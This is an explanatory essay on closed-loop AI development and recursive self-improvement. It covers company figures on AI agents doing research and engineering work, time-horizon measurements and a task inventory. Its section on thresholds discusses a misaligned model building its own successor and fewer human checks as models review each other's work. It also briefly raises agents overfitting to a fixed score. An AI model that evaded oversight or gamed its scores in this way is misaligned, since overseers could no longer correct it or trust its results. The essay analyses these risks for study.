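# Closed-loop AI development: how to judge when AI is building its successors, and how to respond

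## What closed-loop AI development means

In closed-loop AI development, AI models do some of the research and engineering that produces better models, which then do that work better. The loop can be closed to different degrees. A programmer who asks a chatbot for a few lines of code closes it very slightly. In the complete form, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human direction.

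The mathematician I. J. Good described fully closed-loop AI development in 1965, when nobody could attempt it. Parts of the loop are now routine at the companies that build the most capable models. As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, using figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that AI there now finishes 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. People at both companies still choose most of what the models work on.

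### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers start making one by pretraining a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. They feed the network an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The error that remains is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". It comes from repeating one simple step on a vast amount of compute, the processing power used to train models, run experiments and run the finished product.

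In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the variant behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software can mark the final answer right or wrong. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

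This reliance on checkable answers affects how far the loop can close. Pachocki grants that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Much of Salvaggio's scepticism about RSI rests on a similar argument, that models get good at code because code is checkable, which doesn't necessarily make them good at whatever else they would need to improve themselves.

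Developers then evaluate the model. They run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and sometimes combine many benchmarks into a single capability index to compare models from different years. They also look for misalignment, where a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Finally, they deploy the model to the public, often after deploying it to the company's own staff.

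The loop starts to close when staff get access to the new model, because they use it to build the next one. They mostly use it as an agent, which is a model that acts over many steps with tools, for example by writing code, running it and reading the results. The software around the model that makes this possible (its instructions, tools and memory) is called the harness.

### The six phases of AI research and development

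AI research and development (AI R&D) is hard to sort by stage of training, because a task such as writing code for an experiment can be part of pretraining or reinforcement learning. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, decided against sorting the work by stage. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's catalogue of occupations, instead divides AI R&D into more than sixty tasks under six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

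Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at finding bugs. In the decide phase, they settle whether to pursue the idea and how much compute to give it. In the design phase, they turn the idea into an experiment with a specification, and in the build phase they produce the code and the dataset. Running the experiment means launching the training, watching it for trouble and keeping the hardware healthy. The team then analyses the result to find out whether the new model is really better and why, and communicates the finding to the people who decide what happens next.

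Epoch AI divides the work more finely. It splits running into monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping the service to users reliable, and lists separate tasks under each. It separates pieces of work that AI might take over at very different times. It took particular care over tasks that call for research judgement, also called research taste, which is the ability to choose which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. This judgement matters most in the decide phase, and Anthropic still sees a large gap in it between Claude and skilled people.

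OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's own agents by the same six phases. Output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. OpenAI measured output by the volume of text the agents produced, which probably understates planning, since a decision can take one line and the code that follows from it thousands. Epoch AI acknowledges that the list of phases could also miss some progress, because it describes how people do AI research now and a future system might make progress in a completely different way.

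### Degrees of closure

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings subjective, but a similar scale works for the whole loop, and four degrees are enough for most purposes.

At the lowest level, AI is a tool. Between 2023 and 2025, staff at Anthropic asked chatbots for short snippets of code and copied the output into their text editors. A person chose each step and handled every line.

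Next, AI carries out tasks that people set. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days. OpenAI calls a system at this level an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had one.

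In other projects, AI leads and people approve. The best public example is an April 2026 experiment in which Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The unusually clear goal also made this an easy case of its kind. OpenAI wants to go further and build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune (2026)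 describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

There is no real example of full recursive self-improvement yet. In such a case, a version of Claude might conclude that its successor needs a different architecture, design it, assemble the data, run the training, judge the result and put the new model to work on the version after that, without a person choosing any of it. Anthropic expects that by then people would mostly oversee and verify the output of a "virtual lab".

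A company can be at several of these degrees at once. For example, it may use AI only as a tool when deciding what to study, while agents monitor its training runs with almost no human help. Each phase therefore needs its own assessment, because an average across phases can hide the one in which people still do all the work that matters.

### Revising an answer and building a successor

Researchers use "self-improvement" to describe many things, most of them far from building a successor. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classified them by what the system improves and how closed the loop is. A system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights through a training phase, the evaluator that defines "better", or the process of AI research itself. They judge how closed the loop is by who or what validates the improvement.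 With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite validates changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Both axes are needed to understand what a system is doing. A chatbot that rereads and corrects its draft without human review runs a fully closed loop, but it improves only one answer, and the gain is lost when the conversation ends. There may be no gain at all. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. By contrast, a model that writes code for the next model's training run while an engineer reviews each change is helping to build its successor, even though its loop is almost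 fully open.

Only 139 of the 1,250 papers surveyed concern AI that does AI research. Nearly all of the literature is about what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard. Open-ended recursive self-improvement would also change the standard, or the mechanism that produces the improvements. The survey can't establish how far companies have got, because its evidence about industrial practice is limited to what they choose to publish.

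Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the difference into a formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

X is the thing being improved, at version k. Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. When a model revises an essay, X is the essay and the improver doesn't change. When developers train a model on its own best answers, X is the model's weights and the improver is the training recipe, which may stay the same however good the model becomes. The process is recursive when X includes the improver, so that the next round begins with a better one. Liu and colleagues stress that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements.

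Few published systems meet that condition. Of the 45 that *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) covers, 69% measure their progress with automatic checks, such as a test suite or an answer key, and in almost all of them the procedure that makes the improvements is a fixed program.

An AI company is a different sort of improver, made up of its staff, compute and current model. A better model makes the company a better improver only to the extent that the model's new abilities are useful for research. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. For a frontier company, the most defensible answer seems to be the whole laboratory, in which models do a growing share of the work.

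### What Anthropic and OpenAI mean by the term

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) strictly, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI has used a much looser definition. In June 2026, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reported "early signs" of RSI in existing systems and explained the term as "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI".

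OpenAI has not kept to that usage. In November 2025 it wrote of getting closer to "systems capable of recursive self-improvement" (RSI), which places such systems in the future. In September 2026 it said that it did not yet know how to get safely to "full RSI". The word "full" suggests that OpenAI now sees RSI as a matter of degree, with Anthropic's definition at the top of the scale.

A company's engineers could set every goal and review the important changes while a model writes four-fifths of the code, so that the next model arrives sooner. This would be an early stage of recursive self-improvement under OpenAI's June wording, but it would not count as recursive self-improvement under Anthropic's, because people direct the work. Anthropic was in roughly this position in May 2026.

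OpenAI's June definition is loose enough to cover a proposal meant as an alternative to self-improvement. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), writing from Meta's research laboratory, argue that developers should aim for AI that does research together with people, from first ideas through to experiments. The definition applies because AI would be accelerating AI development, even though the purpose of the proposal is to keep people in the work.

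The loose definition is useful for judging whether AI is speeding up AI development, and the strict one for judging whether people still direct it. But OpenAI's blueprint calls for a law requiring companies to track "progress towards RSI", which would mean quite different things under the two definitions. It is clearer to reserve "recursive self-improvement" for the fully closed loop and, for anything short of that, to say how closed the loop is and in which phases.

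### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's addition

The reasoning that makes the fully closed case seem so important is sixty years old. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
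3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Step 3 seems safe. If people designed the first such machine, a far better designer than any person should be able to improve on it, as long as better designs exist. Step 4 needs a further premise, that each generation's improvements are large enough, and come quickly enough, to keep the series going. Good wrote "unquestionably" instead of stating this premise. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, the series slows and eventually stops.

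Quotations of the passage often stop before the condition about docility in step 5. Vernor Vinge's essay on the technological singularity (in The Decoder's copy) includes the condition, along with Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but the five steps don't depend on when the machine arrives.

Premise 1 is also stronger than the argument requires. To design better machines, a machine only has to surpass people at AI R&D, not at everything. Pachocki makes a similar point about AI in general, that it becomes very useful or very dangerous once it exceeds people in enough respects. On this view, the loop could close while models remain worse than people at many other things.

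Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, addressed the gap at step 4 in a blog post of 1 December 2008. He argued that recursion differs in kind from ordinary improvement. People have always used discoveries to make further discoveries, but the human brain that makes them is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the core of I has stayed fixed while X improved. An AI that can redesign its own intelligence has no such fixed core. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, if a process that can make significant progress on other processes is turned on itself, one should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", "FOOM" being Yudkowsky's word for a runaway rise. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely, because gains that lead to further gains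 should either die away or compound, and would look steady only if the two were finely balanced.

Years of fairly smooth AI progress do not refute him, because AI has not yet taken over the whole process of developing AI. But his either/or does not apply directly to a laboratory where people still set directions and factories limit how fast compute arrives. A partly closed loop could lead to something between his two outcomes, and Anthropic thinks this is the most likely near future. It expects development to be substantially automated, with compounding gains in efficiency, while people still choose the research and judge the results.

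### Why people treat closure as a threshold

In AI policy, a threshold is a level of capability or acceleration at which a developer has said it will strengthen its safeguards or take some other action. Developers set thresholds for closing the loop partly because it could speed up progress. As long as people do some necessary part of the work, models can improve no faster than people get through that part. Uplift is how much more a researcher produces with AI than without it, and acceleration is how much faster model capabilities improve than in some earlier period. Because human work limits the pace, uplift can be large while acceleration stays modest. OpenAI says it does not expect the overall pace of progress to match its own figures on code and experiments. If models took over the remaining human work, that limit would disappear. Anthropic expects that the supply of compute, and the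 speed at which AI systems find ways to use it more efficiently, would then determine the pace. Institutions that take months or years to respond to a new model would have to respond to several in that time, unless developers deliberately limited how fast more capable models arrive, which is called pacing.

The other worry is that people will check less of the work. People now review code, decide which results to believe and decide whether to scale a model up, and at each step they can notice that something has gone wrong. Anthropic already finds that its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude helps to produce it, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, but using it also means that one model increasingly checks another's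 work. In a fully closed loop, a misaligned model would be building its own successor, and Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment of today's models could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood". Pachocki sees the core challenge of automating AI research as doing it in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

The two changes can happen separately. A company could double its pace while people still approve every important step, or it could let its reviewers fall behind before the pace has changed much.

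## Which AI research tasks current models can do

Judging how far the loop has closed at a company requires a list of the tasks that go into building a new model, showing which ones a model can do. Epoch AI's catalogue of more than sixty tasks is an adequate starting point, and a company can make a more detailed list from its own records. Testing whether a model can do each task is harder than listing the tasks, because many of them have no agreed measure of success.

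The evidence comes from set tests, session records and finished projects. In a set test, an evaluator gives every model the same task and scores it in the same way, which allows fair comparisons. But evaluators mostly set tasks that they know how to score, and reinforcement learning has already made models good at those. Session records show how often agents succeeded at real work that staff gave them, but staff choose which work to hand over, and the grader is usually another model. Finished projects show what agents produced when allowed to work on one problem at length. They are the most direct evidence of what models can do, but companies choose which ones to publish, so outsiders can't tell how many failed.

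An inventory of these tasks is more useful if it records who chose each goal, who judged the result and how much help the model had, because two success rates that seem to conflict may differ only in these respects. Even a careful inventory will have gaps. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring automated AI R&D or forecasting its progress, and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

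### Measuring tasks by length

The best-known set test covers many tasks at once. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a large suite of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same suite. It then reports each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's original method assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. This gives a curve of the form

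P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of four hours or less. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs, since a model may need only minutes for a task that takes a human 12 hours.

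By this measure, as Anthropic summarises METR's results, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do roughly 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. METR could give only a lower limit of 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was near the top of what the suite could measure.

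Those lengths are approximate. METR times each task using only the people who completed it, and uses a rough estimate where nobody did. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in these human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would put Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as low as about 5 hours or as high as about 28. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

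Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks hardly got harder for models between about two and 30 minutes of human time, though the assumption held fairly well elsewhere. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 fell within the easy range, so it probably represents a smaller gain in ability than the multiple suggests. The rise from an hour and a half to 12 hours is outside that range and doesn't have this problem.

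By late 2026 the suite needed longer tasks. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assessed public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI R&D. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

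Longer tasks worsen ErnestScribbler's difficulty, because having several people spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so more of the human times will have to be estimates. The update also covers only public models, and a company's staff may be using a stronger model than the ones METR assessed, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview before its release.

### How often agents succeed at real work

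A company can count how often AI agents succeed in its own researchers' sessions, which avoids the question of whether a test resembles research. In September 2026, OpenAI had an AI classifier read such sessions, decide whether the agent had succeeded, and sort the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several task lengths. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If agents finished 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 30% without help.

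OpenAI followed this in November with *The jagged frontier*, which measured only unaided work. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen picks out the extremes behind this average. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of checking training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding for inference (running finished models for users).

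These rates could overstate or understate how well agents do at research in general. Researchers seldom hand over tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the tasks in the data are probably easier than the rest. OpenAI's September analysis also dropped sessions with uncertain outcomes, which would tend to remove work that is hard to check. But OpenAI reports that researchers ask for harder things as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down while ability rose.

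Anthropic reports a higher number for what sounds like harder work. It sorts sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, into trivial, routine and substantial tasks, and open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. The grader was again a model, this time another Claude, which counted a session as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections.

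Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% do not show that Claude is far ahead of OpenAI's agents, because the two companies measure different things. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take a person, and an open-ended problem may be a short one. The two companies' staff also ask for different things, and neither grader has marked the other company's sessions. A model that grades from the session record can judge whether the user seemed satisfied, but it may miss a subtle fault in the code that doesn't show until weeks later. Anthropic's figures are most useful for following one company over time, though Anthropic cautions that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term.

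Time horizons based on benchmarks can be much longer than those based on session records. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the two at a success rate of 80%. He found that benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The gap also widened between June and October. The benchmark horizons were converted from each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, not measured directly by METR, so conversion error may explain some of the gap. Familiarity with the code may explain some too, because a person who already knows a company's code finishes a job sooner than a newcomer, and the same job then counts as a shorter task. Neither explanation seems likely to account for a factor of 33. A forecast of what agents will do inside a company should therefore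 use a much shorter time horizon than the benchmark one.

Success rates leave out the work that nobody gave to an agent. Anthropic tried to include that work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The main result is that Claude leads about 26% of the company's AI R&D, which Campbell also reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude rated the result on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

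By "leads", Anthropic seems to mean level 4, one short of full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. The 26% figure is for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

This is the closest any company has come to publishing a complete inventory, and it defines "leads" more strictly than the headline suggests. But it has three weaknesses. Claude judged its own importance, though a separate copy did the judging. The sample includes only work that left a written trace, so it probably misses conversations in which two researchers abandon an idea. And a share of tasks is a poor guide to which tasks matter most, because the remaining 74% could include every decision the next model depends on. Anthropic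 plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor these measures, which would address at least the first weakness.

### Deciding and designing

The first of the six phases of AI R&D is deciding what to do. Anthropic's next-step test is the most direct published attempt to measure a model's judgement in this phase, though only on small decisions. Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were working with Claude on an open-ended question, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher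 had suggested the better step. Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

The 51% score comes from moments when the researcher is known to have gone wrong, so a model could win many of them by suggesting almost any sensible alternative. The score therefore doesn't show that models match a skilled researcher. To account for this, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

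Either sample misleads if one takes it alone. The 129 moments make models look better than they are, because the person's choice is a weak opponent, and the 127 make them look worse, because a strong choice leaves little room to do better. In practice a researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of moment it is. Suppose that a researcher goes astray at a share p of all decisions, and that the two samples are typical of the two kinds. The model would then make the better suggestion in a share

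0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.44p

of cases. This exceeds one half only if p is greater than about 0.68, that is, if the researcher goes wrong more than two times in three. For someone who goes wrong a quarter of the time, the model would have the better idea in about 31% of cases. The sum is rough, since most real decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong, but it suggests how a laboratory should use such a model. Asking it for a second opinion when an investigation has stalled makes sense. Letting it choose every step would, for any reasonably good researcher, make the work worse.

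The rise from 51% to 64% is a separate matter, because all the models faced the same 129 moments. Chance alone gives each percentage a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The improvement would be easier to interpret if Anthropic had also published the trend on the 127 strong moments. A model with better judgement should improve on both samples, while a model that had merely become less likely to suggest what a person would suggest could improve on the first and get worse on the second.

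No published test covers the larger decisions, such as which problem a team should spend six months on or how to divide compute between teams. OpenAI says that its people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A quick test of such choices seems hard to design, because the result may take a year and nobody finds out what the alternative would have produced.

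One of METR's new tasks tested design by asking models to create new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. It also quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them, and thought much more work was needed. The finding is serious for the closed loop because developers need new evaluations for each generation of models, and a system that builds its own successor would need some way to tell whether the successor was better.

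Yet in Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak-to-strong supervision, in which agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the agents designed every experiment and did far better than two researchers. The most likely reason for the difference is that these agents could try a design, see its score and try another. An agent designing an evaluation for METR has no score to check, so it has to anticipate what an experienced evaluator would find worth knowing.

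### Building and running

Models look strongest in the build phase. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

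Anthropic warns against treating 52× as a speedup of real training, because the multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code was. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is less reliable because Anthropic states how long a person would take but not how long Claude worked or how much compute it used, and a person with another week might also have got well beyond 4×. Even so, models are almost certainly now better than most researchers at this task, which consists of trying many changes within a time limit and testing them against a fixed set of checks.

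OpenAI's 25% success rate on inference code belongs to the same phase. Making a small training script faster and writing code that serves a large model are both engineering for speed, but serving code has to work with the rest of a production system and can fail in ways that no test anticipated. An evaluator who knew only the optimisation test would have marked "writing fast code" as done by AI, even though models still fail at a large part of it. Public benchmarks show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that progress has sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and cautions that less checkable tasks may not have seen the same speedup.

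Public coding benchmarks are no longer much use for telling current models apart. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and the fix must pass the project's own tests. In two years, models went from scores in the low single digits to close to the maximum. Scores that high show that models can do this kind of task, but not what else they can do. On maintainability, many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good, though they don't all agree.

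OpenAI's agents do best at running experiments, with a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs. The work suits them because a run produces a steady stream of numbers, and most faults show up in those numbers. But the success rate doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed faults. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time, whereas a missed fault can spoil days of training on expensive hardware. Before leaving a large run to an agent, a company would want to know what share of the 21% of failures were missed faults.

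Agents have also taken over much of the troubleshooting. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers having trouble with experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal technical support channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another human-run channel. This evidence is indirect, but it reflects researchers' own decisions about whether to ask colleagues for help, and it doesn't require anyone to score the agents' answers, as the graded sessions do.

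### Analysing and communicating

Analysis starts with checking whether a result holds up, which CORE-Bench tests on published research. A model receives a paper's code and data, and has to repeat the analysis and see whether it gets the same results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But repeating an analysis that someone else designed is the mechanical part of this phase. Researchers also have to decide what a result means and whether to believe it, and Anthropic lists knowing which results to trust among the things people still do better.

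In one task from METR's update, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. This may bear on AI research because, although the task is quite different from reading a training curve, both require noticing a weak step in a plausible case without an answer key.

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's own capability index. Epoch AI's staff mostly analyse data about AI and write up what they find, so the results probably reflect skill at analysis and communication more than at building models. The standard is also demanding, since a draft that needs an hour of correction fails it but may still save its author a day.

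Communication is the least studied phase. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a success rate for telling the right people about a finding, giving useful feedback on a colleague's plan or recording why a team made a decision. OpenAI's support channels are emptier, which suggests that agents are handling one communication task, answering technical questions. The inventory has to list the other tasks as "unknown" because there is too little evidence to tell whether models can do them.

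### What agents have finished on their own

Success at separate tasks doesn't guarantee success at a project, because a long project gives errors time to accumulate and somebody has to notice when the plan has stopped making sense. The weak-to-strong study is the most complete test so far. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel and tried again. As a formula, Anthropic's score was

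share recovered = (s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the weak supervisor's own result, c is the strong model's after training on correct answers, and s is that of the method under test. If w were 60% and c were 80%, the two researchers' 23% would mean a score of 64.6%, and the agents' 97% would mean 79.4%.

The agents worked for 800 cumulative hours, while two people working for about a week put in perhaps 80, so the study doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher hour for hour. But the agents' compute cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour, and a company can buy many more hours at that price much faster than it can hire people. For research questions where results can be scored reliably, the ability to add hours quickly may matter more than the quality of each hour.

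The more serious reservation is that the method transferred poorly to production-scale models. Agents that spend hundreds of hours improving one score are likely to find some methods that work only on the models and data they are using. This is a common risk of optimizing for a fixed score, though Anthropic does not establish that it happened here. A human team would want to know whether the method works elsewhere before calling the problem solved, but the agents' score did not measure this. The study suggests that agents are good at designing and running experiments, and leaves open whether they can tell a general finding from one that holds only in their own setup.

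Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is an older example in which the result did reach production. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Among other things, AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This is a real instance of the loop, since Gemini helped reduce the time needed to train its successors. It also shows that a large improvement in one part of training can have a small effect overall. The two percentages imply that the code took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

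In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much smaller loop called autoresearch, which anyone with a single suitable graphics processor can run. A person writes the instructions in plain English. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains it for five minutes, keeps the change if the model predicts held-out text better, and discards it otherwise. The agent can run about a hundred experiments in a night. Karpathy reported that in one run of about two days, it tried some 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. With those changes combined, training a somewhat larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took 11% less time. The gain is not trivial, because Karpathy had already tuned the script by hand.

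Autoresearch's code is open, so outsiders can see which decisions a person still makes. The agent may change anything in the training script, including the size of the model, but it doesn't choose the measure, the five-minute limit or how the data are prepared. A change that helps only in longer training would be discarded, even if it might be valuable at full scale. In AlphaEvolve and the weak-to-strong study, people also chose the problem and how to score it before the agents began.

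Some finished projects involve no research question. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses Claude, by a factor of one thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the project should not be counted as saving four years of labour. It shows that agents can finish long, repetitive engineering jobs, and that they make some jobs worth doing that weren't before.

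### A worked inventory

The table below applies one rule to all this evidence. A task counts as "unaided" if agents succeed in more than half of their attempts without help, or if they do better than skilled people in a test. It counts as "with help" if agents contribute but usually need a person to correct their work or select from it. The last column lists work that the companies say people still do, and work that nobody has shown models can do well. "Unaided" covers only the work after a person has set the task, so it is a weaker claim than level 5 on Epoch AI's scale. The entries are for late 2026, and a company with its own records should replace them with its own rates.

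| Phase | Unaided, once a person has set the task | With help | By people, or not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | None shown | Choosing the next step when an investigation has stalled | Choosing problems, dividing compute, deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy |
| Design | Experiments that aim at a fixed numerical score | Methods that must also work on production-scale models | New evaluations that experts find useful |
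| Build | Speeding up code against fixed checks; fixing bugs that a test suite can confirm | Code for serving models (25% unaided at OpenAI); many research tasks of four to eight hours | Choosing the goals and the checks |
| Run | Monitoring training runs (79% at OpenAI); much routine troubleshooting | Long runs in which a missed fault would be costly | Keeping hardware healthy (no published rate) |
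| Analyse | Rerunning a published paper's code and confirming its results | Analyses for publication, which fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard | Deciding which results to trust |
| Communicate | Answering many technical questions | Drafting reports | Feedback on plans, and advice to those who decide (no published rate) |

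## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI progress

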